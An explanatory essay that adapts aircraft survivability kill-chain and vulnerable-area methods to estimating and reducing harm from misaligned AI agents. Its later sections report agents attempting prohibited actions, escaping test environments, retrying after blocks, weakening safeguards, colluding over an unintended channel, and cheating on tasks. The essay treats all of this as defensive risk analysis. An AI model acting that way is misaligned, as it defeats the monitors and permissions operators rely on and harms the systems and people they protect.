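# Aircraft survivability analysis applied to containing misaligned AI agents

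## What do survivability engineers mean by susceptibility, vulnerability and a kill chain?

Aircraft combat survivability is the branch of aeronautical engineering concerned with keeping military aircraft flying under enemy fire. Its engineers define survivability as an aircraft's capability to avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment, and they measure avoiding and withstanding separately. Susceptibility is the probability that a weapon hits the aircraft. Vulnerability is the probability that a hit, if one occurs, destroys the aircraft or ends its mission. Multiplying the two gives the probability of a kill, and survivability is measured as one minus that probability.

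Engineers have since extended the method from guns and missiles to cyber attacks on aircraft. It may also be suitable for designing and assessing the safeguards around an AI agent that might be working against the people who run it. Whether it is depends on details that short summaries often omit, such as what counts as a kill and what each probability is conditional on.

### From Vietnam losses to a design subject

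The United States lost about 5,000 aeroplanes and helicopters in combat in Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1973, roughly one for every thousand sorties. Those losses led to the charter of a Joint Technical Coordinating Group on Aircraft Survivability in 1971, according to *Joint Aircraft Survivability Program (JASP)*, a fiscal 2024 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The group first worked on making aircraft harder to detect and better able to withstand a hit. Later it took up computer modelling, and it helped turn survivability into a design discipline with a formal curriculum at the Naval Postgraduate School. JASP replaced the group in 2003 and still manages the main simulation tools for estimating survivability.

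Early survivability work lacked a common vocabulary because government agencies and manufacturers had worked on the problem separately, and each had coined its own terms. JTCG/AS's *Proposed MIL-STD-XXX Aircraft Nonnuclear Survivability/Vulnerability Terms* (1976), a draft that General Dynamics had finished in July 1974, was an attempt to standardize them. But even this draft used "susceptibility" inconsistently. It tied susceptibility to the probability of a hit, then described vulnerability reduction as any design technique that lowers an aircraft's "susceptibility to damage" once a threat acts on it.

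MIL-STD-2069, a standard for whole survivability programmes, followed. Alibris's blurb for the field's main textbook dates the military standard behind the discipline to 1981. Novak (1986), in the master's thesis *A case study of a combat aircraft's single hit vulnerability*, summarised the standard's central demand as making survivability a design requirement from the first concept through the whole life of the weapon system. Novak's reason was that changing a design on paper is much cheaper than modifying an existing airframe. The standard sets out ten tasks, starting with identifying the missions and expected threats. The others include separate assessments of vulnerability and susceptibility, trade-off studies, and an assessment of how well crews could repair combat damage.

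Novak's supervisor, Robert Ball, developed his course notes into what Novak called the first textbook to examine the whole subject from both the design and the analysis side. It came out in 1985. The second edition, *The fundamentals of aircraft combat survivability analysis and design* (2003), seems to be the latest. DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, still bases a three-day course on it. DSIAC's *Aircraft Combat Survivability 101* covers the core ideas, including kill-chain calculations, online in about four hours.

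### Hits and kills

An aircraft is hit when a damage mechanism (a fragment, a blast wave, an incendiary) reaches it, even if the munition never touches it. The glossary to the National Research Council's *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006) includes hits from munitions that explode on contact and from those with proximity fuzes, which explode nearby. Bryant's *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability* defines avoiding as escaping every such mechanism, and withstanding as taking one or more hits and "eventually" functioning, still in flight, at a useful or acceptable level. The word "eventually" allows for recovery, so an aircraft that loses a flight-control channel and regains control a few seconds later has withstood the hit.

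Bryant's tutorial, which also applies the method to cyber attack, distinguishes an attrition kill, in which the aircraft is permanently lost, from a mission kill, in which it returns without completing its mission. Novak's thesis describes the functions underlying this distinction. Flight-essential functions keep the aircraft in the air through lift, thrust and control. Mission-essential functions are those the crew needs for the current task, so they change during the sortie. An attack aircraft's weapons-delivery system, for example, is mission-essential over the target but not during take-off, climb or cruise. A fragment that destroys the bomb release therefore causes a mission kill if it hits before the attack, but only damage that needs repair if it hits afterwards.

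A probability of kill means little unless the type of kill is specified. JTCG/AS defines it as the probability that an aircraft will not survive a *defined* damage level in *specified* engagements. An aircraft can have a low probability of permanent loss to a given missile but a high probability of mission failure, and a different missile would change both figures.

Vulnerability, too, depends on the weapon. The National Research Council gives the usual measure of a weapon's lethality as the probability of a kill given a hit, which is what aircraft designers call vulnerability. This probability depends on both the weapon and the target. According to DOT&E, for example, the largest vulnerability of fixed-wing aircraft is fire started by a weapon's impact. In one typical sequence, a fragment flashes as it punches through the leading edge of a wing, fuel spurts from the tank behind, and the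 flash ignites the fuel in an empty space called a dry bay. The outcome depends on both the fragment and where the designer put the tank.

Survivability engineers use "vulnerability" to mean the chance that an aircraft will not survive a hit, whereas in computer security a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Bryant warns that the two professions use several key terms very differently and that neither is likely to give up its own definitions.

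### The kill chain

A missile battery can do nothing until some part of the air defence has found an aircraft, judged it hostile and supplied a track to steer by, as USAFA's *Kill Chain & the EW Framework*, a US Air Force Academy course reading on electromagnetic warfare, points out. A kill chain is the ordered list of such steps, all of which must succeed before the aircraft is lost. Bryant's version begins when the aircraft enters the combat zone, and it has six steps:

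1. A weapon is active and searching for aircraft (P_A).
2. Its sensors detect the aircraft (P_D|A).
3. The defenders track the aircraft, work out a firing solution and launch (P_L|D).
4. The missile or shell flies out and reaches an intercept (P_I|L).
5. It hits the aircraft (P_H|I).
6. The hit kills the aircraft (P_K|H).

The vertical bar means "given", and a conditional probability is the chance of one event among cases where another has already happened. If 100 missiles reach an intercept and 30 hit, P_H|I is 0.3, no matter how many other missiles never reached an intercept.

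Multiplying the six gives the probability of a kill:

P_K = P_A × P_D|A × P_L|D × P_I|L × P_H|I × P_K|H

The product of the first five factors is P_H, the probability of a hit, which is the aircraft's susceptibility. The last factor, P_K|H, is its vulnerability. The formula then shortens to P_K = P_H × P_K|H, and the probability of survival is P_S = 1 − P_K.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that the six factors are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first five multiply to 0.06, so the aircraft is hit in 6% of such encounters. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a P_K of 0.024 and a P_S of 0.976, so the weapon fails in more than 97% of encounters even though each step has at least a 40% chance of success.

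Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of completing the chain, even if the steps are not independent. This works because each step can happen only if the one before it has happened, and each factor counts only those cases. The result is no longer guaranteed to be exact if the steps are measured in separate tests under different conditions. The same error can occur when people multiply the failure rates of several safeguards.

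Since the weapon has to complete every step, blocking any one of them is enough, and Bryant describes most practical survivability engineering as finding ways to "break the chain". A stealthy shape lowers the chance of detection. Jamming disrupts tracking, and flares can draw off a heat-seeking missile in its last seconds. If the aircraft is hit anyway, duplicate hydraulic lines on opposite sides of the fuselage make it unlikely that a single fragment cuts both. Redundancy without separation helps much less, because a backup pump bolted next to the main one may be destroyed by the same blast.

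Halving any factor in the formula halves P_K. In the invented example, cutting the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.25 brings P_K down to 0.012, and so does cutting the probability of a kill given a hit from 0.4 to 0.2. The engineer should therefore work on the weakest link, meaning the one whose probability falls by the largest proportion for a given amount of money, added weight or lost performance.

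Physics determines how hard it is to lower some of these factors. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the beam. Large cuts in cross-section therefore bring only modest cuts in range, according to the Academy's reading. Removing nine-tenths of the reflection still leaves the radar with about 56% of its former range. This can still be worthwhile, because a shorter range gives the defenders less time to track and launch, which lowers the next factor too.

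Bryant calls the chain with its probabilities a tool for determining the best mitigations, "not a prediction". If two designs differ only at the fifth step, with P_H|I at 0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other, the second has half the P_K of the first whether P_A is 0.8 or 0.2, because P_A appears in both products and cancels. But reducing P_A from 0.8 to 0.2 divides each design's P_K by four. An analyst with poor intelligence about the enemy can therefore rank the two designs with some confidence but have little idea how many aircraft will return.

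Cancellation works only if the change does not affect the other steps, and armour that lowers vulnerability may also make the aircraft heavier, slower and easier to hit. Deciding how much to spend also requires the absolute P_K, which a ranking does not give. Halving a P_K of 0.024 may justify a lot of extra weight, while halving one of 0.00002 probably does not.

Absolute numbers also matter because risk accumulates, so a small error in the estimated risk per sortie can become a large error in the forecast for many sorties. Bryant notes that planners can use the chain to model expected losses over a campaign. If every sortie carries the same risk and the outcomes are independent, the chance of surviving *n* sorties is P_S to the power *n*. At the average loss rate in Southeast Asia, one in a thousand, an aircraft had about a 90% chance of surviving 100 sorties. At the invented P_K of 0.024,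 the chance would be about 9%.

Another weakness of the single chain is that it describes only one route to a kill. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (2025) defines the chain from the attacker's side, as the events that must occur for a mission to succeed, and argues that networked forces need "kill webs" with several paths to the same result. These extra paths make the defender's job harder, because jamming one radar breaks only the chains that run through it, and a second battery with its own sensor still has its full chance of a kill. With two independent routes, each at the invented P_K of 0.024, the combined probability of a kill is 1 − 0.976², or about 0.047. An analyst therefore has to find out how many other routes exist before relying on the product for one.

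### From aircraft to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own actions over many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. A misaligned agent pursues ends its operators do not want. Developers try to train such tendencies out. AI control refers to measures meant to keep the agent from causing serious harm even if that training has failed. These include restricting its access to files and networks, having a second program check its actions, and requiring a person's approval before it does anything irreversible.

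Operators seldom rely on one safeguard. Defence in depth means arranging several so that if a harmful action gets past one, another may still stop it. Each safeguard is a layer, and its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it fails to stop. A harmful action has to get through every layer in its path, just as a missile has to complete every step of the kill chain. Multiplying the miss rates gives a sound estimate of how often harmful actions get through all the layers only if the layers do not tend to fail on the same cases.

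AI safety researchers have no settled way to apply these aircraft terms, but one proposal is to treat the defended system as the aircraft. The defended system is the computers, data and people that the agent's actions can affect, and the agent is the source of the threat. A hit is a harmful action that the agent carries out, and a kill is a loss that the operators defined beforehand as unacceptable and that nobody undoes in time. Susceptibility is then the probability of a hit, and vulnerability is the probability that a hit leads to a kill.

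Suppose an agent with access to a company's database tries to delete the customer records. If the permission system refuses the command, there is no hit. If the command runs and the staff restore the records from a backup within the hour, there is a hit without a kill, as with the aircraft that regains control after losing a channel. If the backup was in the same account and the agent deleted it too, the result is a kill. The permission system lowers susceptibility. A separate backup lowers vulnerability but not susceptibility, so the distinction helps in deciding where the next month of engineering work should go.

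The method fits AI agents imperfectly from its first step. An air force wants P_A, the chance of meeting an active weapon, to be as low as possible, but a company that deploys an agent deliberately brings the possible threat inside its own systems because it wants the agent's work. No published work seems to apply the whole method to containing AI agents, including the chain of probabilities, the vulnerability assessment and the trade-offs between designs. The closest is Bryant's adaptation for cyber attacks on aircraft, which replaces the warhead with malicious code.

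## How can the kill chain be rewritten for software and for an AI agent?

Malicious code can disable an aircraft without anything striking it, so engineers had to decide what counts as a hit before they could analyse cyber attacks like any other threat. Weinman's 2020 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability*, redefined the discipline's terms for cyber threats and proposed a matching kill chain. Bryant's 2021 tutorial of the same title presents the old and new definitions side by side.

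### Cyber attacks on aircraft

In Bryant's version, a hit occurs when an attacker's code, already implanted in the aircraft's systems, runs and causes a malfunction. Code that sits in a flight computer without running has not hit the aircraft, although a computer-security team would call the computer compromised. Vulnerability is then the probability that the malfunction kills the aircraft or its mission. Recovery matters more here than with missiles, because a crew can't replace a severed hydraulic line in flight but may be able to reload clean software.

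The tutorial covers only weapons that take effect in flight, so an attack on a ground maintenance network matters only as a way to reach the aircraft. Bryant expects most successful attacks to end in mission kills, since the components needed for the mission are easier targets than those that keep the aircraft flying. Attacks that could destroy the aircraft still get priority.

In *Applying the Tenets of Aircraft Combat Survivability to Achieve Cyber Resilience*, Barnett (2022) criticized military computer-security practice for assuming that the attacker has access (P_H = 1) and that any compromise is catastrophic (P_K|H = 1). Under those assumptions, every software flaw appears to mean a lost aircraft, and engineers have no basis for fixing one flaw before another. Barnett, who led cyber integration at the Pentagon's Program Executive Office for Aviation, wanted engineers to estimate the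 two probabilities separately, as they do for missiles.

Bryant acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison with missiles. A warhead's effects follow physical laws and engineers can reproduce them in a laboratory, whereas the effects of code are hard to predict. Analysts can build kinetic models from more than a century of air combat, but as of 2021 nobody had used cyber weapons against aircraft on a large scale. A missile strike is usually obvious, but a cyber attacker will probably hide the attack, and the crew may blame an ordinary fault. Estimates for cyber weapons also go out of date sooner, because defenders can fairly easily neutralize malicious code once they know about it, while a missile remains lethal after the enemy has studied it. In *Modeling Cyber Survivability*, Bryant (2024) still described many of the tools for simulating cyber threats as immature and unvalidated.

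The tutorial's worked example averages experts' judgements of each step in one attack scenario. The same experts then rescored the scenario with an added intrusion detection system, which monitors the main data bus connecting the aircraft's computers for suspicious messages.

| Step | Original design | With intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary has an active cyber weapon and is searching for the aircraft | 79.1% | 79.1% |
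| The adversary finds the aircraft in cyberspace | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| The adversary picks a path in and launches the code | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| The code implants itself | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| The code activates | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| The malfunction kills the aircraft or its mission | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| **Probability of a kill (P_K)** | **16.2%** | **7.3%** |

The first five figures in the original design multiply to 18.0%, which is the aircraft's susceptibility. Its vulnerability is 90%. Intrusion detection cuts the figure for the implantation step by 55%, and P_K falls by the same proportion. To get the same result by hardening the aircraft against malfunctions, the engineers would have to reduce its vulnerability from 90% to about 41%.

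This assumes that intrusion detection affects no other step, and Bryant notes that the experts saw no major effects on the others. A real attacker might adapt, though. If the detection system led attackers to search harder for a path and the third step became certain, P_K would be 11.3%, still well below the original figure. But if attackers learned to disguise their code and the probability of implantation recovered to 60%, P_K would rise back to 14.6% and the detection system would be of little use.

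### Four steps for an agent

With an AI agent in the weapon's place, much of the early part of the aircraft chain drops out. A missile crew has to find its target and launch something at it, but the operator of an AI agent has already connected the agent to the computers it could harm. Four steps remain for each task the agent performs:

1. **Attempt.** The agent tries to take an action that would be harmful if it went through.
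2. **Reach.** The agent has the access that the action needs, such as a password, a network connection or permission to change a database.
3. **Pass.** No layer stops the action. The monitoring software lets it through, and so does any person whose approval it needs.
4. **Loss.** The harm is unacceptable and nobody undoes it in time, so it counts as a kill.

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so

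P_K = P_attempt × P_reach × P_pass × P_loss

The product of the first three probabilities is the susceptibility, and P_loss is the vulnerability. Operators should count each safeguard in only one step. If the permission system refuses a command to delete customer records, the agent lacks reach. If the agent has permission but a second AI program reads the command and blocks it, the action fails to pass. Counting the same refusal in both steps would make the system look safer than it is.

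No publication sets out the chain in exactly this form, though several recent papers contain parts of it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) splits the chance that an agent exceeds its limits into the chance that it makes a forbidden attempt and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt take effect. The second chance corresponds to reach and pass together. Bouke counts an action as an attempt regardless of intent, so an agent that deletes the backups through a misunderstanding has made the same attempt as one that set out to destroy them. This is sensible because an operator can find forbidden commands in a log but not the motives behind them.

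The split greatly changes how test results look. In one study that Bouke reviewed, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. The second case would look worse if only attempts were counted, but the model's surroundings stopped about 87% of those attempts, compared with half in the first.

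P_attempt can also vary for the same model, depending on whether the agent still has its rules in context. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment. When an agent's history grows too long for it to hold, the software around it replaces the history with a summary, and in some runs the summary left out the rules about what the agent was not allowed to do. When a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 9% of runs if they still had the rules and in 55% if they had lost them. Nothing in the simulation blocked the action once it was available, so these are attempt rates as well as success rates. None of the tasks involved a hostile instruction, and agents could always finish by permitted means.

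Ying and colleagues also report no violations in runs where no forbidden action was available. This follows from their definition, which counts only unauthorized actions that take effect, so the result confirms that reach is a necessary step but is not evidence of how agents behave.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) set out the closest published chain for an AI agent. It models such an incident as five conditional events: the agent takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score, gets out of its assigned environment, obtains usable access, keeps it for long enough to act, and escapes detection. The shortcut is an attempt, and the other four events divide roughly between reach and pass.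 The chain ends when the agent affects an outside system. It has no loss step, so in survivability terms it models only susceptibility.

Ozer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of safeguards. Incidents occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak safeguards, 1.9% with strong network isolation, 1.1% with strong monitoring and 0.3% with all safeguards strong. The inputs are the modellers' judgements, and they warn against reading the percentages as forecasts. They trust the ordering more, because weak safeguards came last and the full set came first in all 300 repetitions with the model's coefficients varied by up to 25%. The repetitions give only limited reassurance, because in the equations a stronger safeguard lowers at least one probability and never raises another, so the full set was bound to come out best. Like Bryant's example, the model leaves out safeguards that make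 another step easier.

Capability is not a step in the four-step formula, but in the model's equations it raises four of the five probabilities. A more capable agent may be better at finding passwords and at evading a monitor. If an upgrade doubled P_reach and P_pass, P_K would quadruple even though nobody had weakened a safeguard.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scores for a model's traits rather than probabilities for successive steps. It scored 13 models for misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the scores. Across models, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with the rate of failure in simulated scenarios. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. This is decent evidence that dangerous conduct needs several factors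 at once. But the scores come from separate benchmarks and are not conditional probabilities, so halving one would not necessarily halve the failures. The product also leaves out the model's surroundings, so a model would get the same score in a sealed test environment as it would with the passwords to a bank's live systems.

### How bad a loss has to be

Estimating P_loss requires a definition of loss, which developers have sometimes omitted. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case did not define "severe harm" and defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

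The reviewers' examples show how much the choice of threshold matters. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers present this as a case of severe harm, although it falls short of their billion-dollar threshold. If that were the only threshold, Knight Capital's loss would count the same as no loss. The other example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, exceeds the threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

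*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) avoids this by grading events into several levels by severity and persistence. The lowest level, deviation, covers harm or inconvenience too minor to concern national planners. Bounded loss of control means great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and strict loss of control means extreme and permanent damage, such as human extinction. A company would need finer distinctions at the lower end, since the destruction of all its customer records might count only as deviation.

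P_loss then becomes a set of probabilities, each for a loss of a given level or worse, much as aircraft analysts report attrition kills and mission kills separately. Each level also needs its own time limit. Restoring deleted records within an hour may be quick enough for a mail-order company, but an hour would have been too slow for Knight Capital. If the agent has sent the records to an outsider, restoring them from a backup won't undo the disclosure.

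*Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) instead uses a single average, the expected mission loss, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the share of mission capability it would destroy. A 10% chance of losing half the capability gives an expected loss of 5%. This measure allows for partial losses and makes it easy to compare repairs on a fixed budget. However, a 5% chance of losing everything also gives 5%, and an operator might reasonably treat that as much worse if the loss were permanent.

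### One task and a million tasks

Some invented numbers show what the chain implies for an agent in regular use. Suppose that the agent attempts a harmful action in one task in a thousand, has the necessary access in 20% of those cases, and gets past every layer in 5% of the cases that remain. Suppose also that 30% of the harmful actions it carries out end in an unacceptable loss. Then

P_K = 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.000003

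or three in a million per task. In a million tasks one would expect 1,000 attempts, of which 200 have the access they need. Ten of those pass all the layers and three end in a loss. The susceptibility is one in 100,000 and the vulnerability is 30%.

Three in a million sounds safe. But risk accumulates over tasks as it does over sorties. Over a million tasks, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.95

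and it passes 50% after about 231,000 tasks. The formula requires the tasks to be independent, which they would not be if, for example, every copy of the agent shared a flaw.

This agent is very safe by the standards of air combat. The American loss rate per sortie in Southeast Asia was more than 300 times higher than the agent's rate of three in a million. At the agent's rate, a pilot would have had a 99.97% chance of surviving 100 sorties. The 5,000 aircraft lost in that war imply about five million sorties, so the agent's rate would have meant about 15 losses.

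An air force, though, plans for some aircraft losses and asks whether enough aircraft will remain to carry on. If an AI operator has defined a loss as something that must never happen, the relevant figure is the chance of completing the whole campaign without one, which here is only 5%. To raise it to 99% over a million tasks, the operator would have to cut P_K about 300-fold, to about one in 100 million. Halving all four probabilities would cut P_K only 16-fold and leave a 17% chance of a loss. Cutting the reach and pass probabilities to a tenth of their present values, and the loss probability to a third, would be enough.

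How alarming the 95% is depends on how severe the loss is. Suppose 30% of harmful actions cause at least an hour's outage, 3% cause at least the permanent loss of important data, and 0.01% cause a disaster that extends beyond the company. Over a million tasks, the chances of at least one such event are 95%, 26% and 0.1% respectively. A company might accept the 95% chance of an outage but still refuse to run the agent because of the 0.1% chance of a disaster.

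The analysis also needs a definition of a task. A sortie starts at take-off and ends at landing, but an agent's task could be a five-minute edit or a week of unsupervised programming. Bouke found 17 units in use across 102 agent evaluations, including a single tool use and a minute of running time. A risk of three in a million per tool use can be far greater than three in a million per task, because one task may involve hundreds of tool uses.

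### Where an agent differs from a missile

Unlike a missile, which starts outside the aircraft, an AI agent starts inside the system it might harm. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out that the models AI companies use internally often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an agent with an employee's permissions as having a privileged "insider" position, from which it might influence how the company trains its next models.

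Aircraft cyber survivability offers a partial precedent for rewriting the kill chain. Bryant modelled an attack on a notional drone in which malicious code comes aboard through the supply chain and a radio signal later triggers it. This shortens the chain to two steps, with mean probabilities of 50% and 75%, and the attack succeeds about 37% of the time. When Bryant added the attack to a simulated bombing mission, drone losses over 50 runs rose from 10 to 42, and the average number of targets hit fell from 4.4 to 2.5 out of five. The method can therefore handle a threat that is already aboard, but the implanted code has a single planned effect, whereas an agent can keep choosing what to do next.

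An agent can, for instance, weaken the safeguards first. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case distinguish routes by which a model directly causes severe harm from "precursor" routes, in which a model weakens the company's safety systems and a later model takes advantage. Safeguards may also decay without misalignment if staff rely too heavily on AI. The four-step chain can treat weakening a safeguard as a harmful action, but the consequences appear in other tasks. If one unnoticed change disabled all the layers in the invented example, P_pass would rise from 0.05 to 1 and P_K for every later task would be 20 times higher. Operators would therefore need a way to detect changes to the safeguards, and would have to update their estimates after each one.

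Another difficulty is that removing an agent's access also prevents the useful work that needed it, whereas an air force gives up nothing it wants when it jams an enemy radar. In one of Ying and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had to replace old passwords and keys but was forbidden to revoke a key that was still in use. Agents that had lost the rules did so in 52% of runs. In a real company, the same permission might well cover both the safe and the harmful action, so P_reach for the harmful one would be close to 1 whenever the agent could do its job at all. Switching the agent off brings P_K to zero, just as keeping an aircraft in its hangar protects it from missiles, so P_K is meaningful only alongside a measure of how much useful work the agent completes.

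Agents can also take steps in an unexpected order. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* contrasts the military kill chain with the seven-stage cyber kill chain that Lockheed Martin published in 2011, in which an attacker can skip stages. This is a reason to keep the agent's chain short. An agent that can wipe a database with one command does not need to keep its access for long, so including the persistence step from Ozer and colleagues' chain would understate the danger. A loss from an agent's action is hard to imagine without an attempt, the necessary access and the failure of every layer of defense in the way.

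The order of the first steps does not affect the product, provided that each factor counts only the cases left by the one before. For example, the agent might find a password by chance and only then attempt something harmful. P_reach is the share of *attempts* for which the agent has access. Measuring the share of all tasks in which it has access could greatly underestimate P_reach if the agent waits for access before attempting harm.

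Repetition is a bigger problem for the formula. An agent can try again after a refusal, whereas a missile that misses is gone. Bouke describes an OpenAI run from May 2026 in which an agent was blocked in its assigned task and made an out-of-scope attempt. The attempt failed on the intended channel, but an unintended write then got through elsewhere. In the invented example, if an agent with the necessary access makes 20 tries, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, which raises P_K from 3 to 38 in a million.

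The risk therefore depends heavily on what happens after a blocked try. In Bouke's model, escaping competes with other ways for a run to end, such as finishing the task, stopping voluntarily or being shut down by a monitor. Suppose that each blocked try has a 50% chance of causing a shutdown. Each try then has a 5% chance of success and a 47.5% chance of ending the run harmlessly, so even with unlimited tries the agent succeeds in 5 ÷ 52.5, or about 9.5%, of cases. The monitor still misses the same share of harmful actions, but P_K rises to less than 6 in a million instead of 38. Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop may also help. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks on which GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could refer the task to a person.

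An agent may also switch to another route. For example, instead of deleting records directly through the database, it could alter a clean-up script that someone else runs at night. Bryant's 2025 article handles alternative routes with attack trees, which are diagrams that start from a loss and branch into the ways an attacker could cause it. If the attack needs every branch, the analyst multiplies the branches' probabilities. If any one branch is enough and the branches are independent, the probability is one minus the product of their probabilities of failure. The tree excludes the adversary's decision to attack. An AI operator could likewise keep P_attempt as a separate first term and replace the single figures for reach and pass with a tree.

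Even a tree drawn for one task may be too narrow when agents can communicate. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel nobody intended them to have, and about 700 later joined the intrusion. If one agent found a password, it could give all the others reach. An analyst who estimated P_reach from agents working alone would have been wrong for nearly every agent. When agents can communicate, it makes more sense to draw the chain for the whole group and everything they share.

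## Can vulnerable area be calculated for what an agent is allowed to do?

In the invented example of an agent's kill chain, 30% of the harmful actions that went through ended in an unacceptable loss. Aircraft engineers calculate the matching figure for a whole aircraft from its parts, using a quantity called vulnerable area, and this shows them which parts contribute most to it. An operator could try the same with an agent's permissions, meaning the things the surrounding software lets it do, such as reading a folder, sending email or deleting a database. Much of the method carries over, but it assumes that hits land at random, and an agent that wants to cause harm does not choose its actions at random.

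### From a drawing to a probability

Engineers start the analysis by defining the kill they want to prevent. They grade attrition kills by whether the aircraft is lost immediately, within 30 seconds, within five minutes or within 30 minutes. Novak used the five-minute level, the usual choice, to assess the A-20 Eliminator, an attack aircraft Novak had designed for a course. The threat was a single 100-grain fragment (about 6.5 grams) flying at 4,000 feet per second.

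Engineers then list the critical components, those whose damage could cause the kill. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they work upwards from the parts, listing every way each component can fail and how the failure affects the rest of the aircraft. A damage mode and effects analysis adds the damage the weapon could do, including secondary damage such as fire. In a fault tree, they work downwards from the loss of the aircraft to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The tree makes backups easy to see. For example, it shows that the A-20 loses all thrust only if both engines fail, but can lose its only pilot to a single hit.

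The calculation also needs, for each critical component, the probability that a hit on it destroys its function. This is written P_k|h, and the equivalent for the whole aircraft is P_K|H. Novak assigned 1.0 to the pilot, 0.4 to a hydraulic pump and 0.3 to an engine. Lomazzi, Cadini and colleagues (2022) write in *Vulnerability assessment to projectiles* that these numbers are hard to determine because they require testing, combat data and engineering judgement.

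Geometry supplies the rest. A component's presented area, A_p, is the area it shows to the threat, and its vulnerable area is

A_v = A_p × P_k|h

A fuel tank that shows 10 square feet and has a 0.3 chance of being fatal when hit (invented figures) has a vulnerable area of 3 square feet. No particular 3 square feet of the tank are the deadly ones. The tank is simply as dangerous to the aircraft as a 3-square-foot part on which every hit is fatal. Adding up the vulnerable areas gives A_V for the whole aircraft, and if a hit is equally likely to land anywhere on the aircraft's presented area, A_P, then

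P_K|H = A_V ÷ A_P

Adding up the components' vulnerable areas works only if no fragment can pass through two critical components, and the components in an aircraft are packed too tightly for that. So engineers lay a grid over a view of the aircraft from the threat's direction and draw a straight line, called a shotline, through each square. For each shotline, they list the components it passes through, calculate the chance that a hit along it kills the aircraft, and multiply that chance by the area of the square. They then add up the results to get the aircraft's vulnerable area.

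Novak used one-foot squares and followed three of the lines by hand. Lomazzi and colleagues wrote software that draws a line every 25 millimetres, repeats this from 540 directions and tracks how the projectile slows down. On one line through a simplified attack helicopter, a rifle bullet passes through the pilot and the gearbox casing, loses more than half its speed in the near wall of the engine and stops in the far wall. The same bullet has a 14.3% chance of killing the helicopter from straight ahead but about 5.5% from straight behind, where the seats stop most of the rounds that would otherwise reach the crew.

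### Three lines through one aircraft

Novak's first shotline enters through the cockpit. It passes through the pilot, a control linkage for the tail, a fuel tank and a structural beam, none of which has a backup. Because other parts of the aircraft shield them and slow the fragment, Novak lowered their kill probabilities to 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The aircraft survives only if it survives all four, so its chance is

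0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.05

and the kill probability along the line is 0.95. The square therefore has a vulnerable area of 0.95 square feet. Adding the components' separate vulnerable areas would have given 1.5 square feet, which is more than the square contains.

The second shotline shows the effects of redundancy and of spreading damage. Two of the components on it, a hydraulic line and another beam, have backups elsewhere in the aircraft. No fragment on this line can destroy both a component and its backup, so Novak left the two components out of the calculation.

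The line also passes through a fuel tank beside the left engine's air inlet. A hit on the tank has a 0.15 chance of causing a fatal fire. It also sends a pressure wave through the fuel, which may split the tank and spill fuel into the inlet, where the engine sucks it in. Novak put the chance of losing the aircraft this way at 0.25, although the engine is far from the fragment's path. Together, these give the tank a kill probability of 1 − 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.36.

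| Kill probability on the second shotline | Damage stays in the tank | Damage spreads to the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| With backups | 0.816 | 0.862 |

Redundancy thus lowers the kill probability from 0.908 to 0.862, and spreading damage raises it from 0.816 to 0.862. The thesis gives the vulnerable area of this square as 0.979 square feet, but it should be 0.862. Novak also counted the loss of the left engine as the loss of the aircraft here, but treated the two engines as backups for each other on the third shotline. A fuel-fed fire might justify the difference. Otherwise, the right figure for the line is 0.816.

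On the third shotline, the fragment goes through the left engine and then the right one. Their kill probabilities are 0.25 and 0.15, so one hit has a 0.0375 chance of destroying both. This overlap raises the line's overall kill probability only slightly, from 0.898 to 0.902, because five other critical components on the line already make a hit fatal about 90% of the time. If the engines had been the only critical components there, the overlap would have raised the kill probability from zero to 0.0375.

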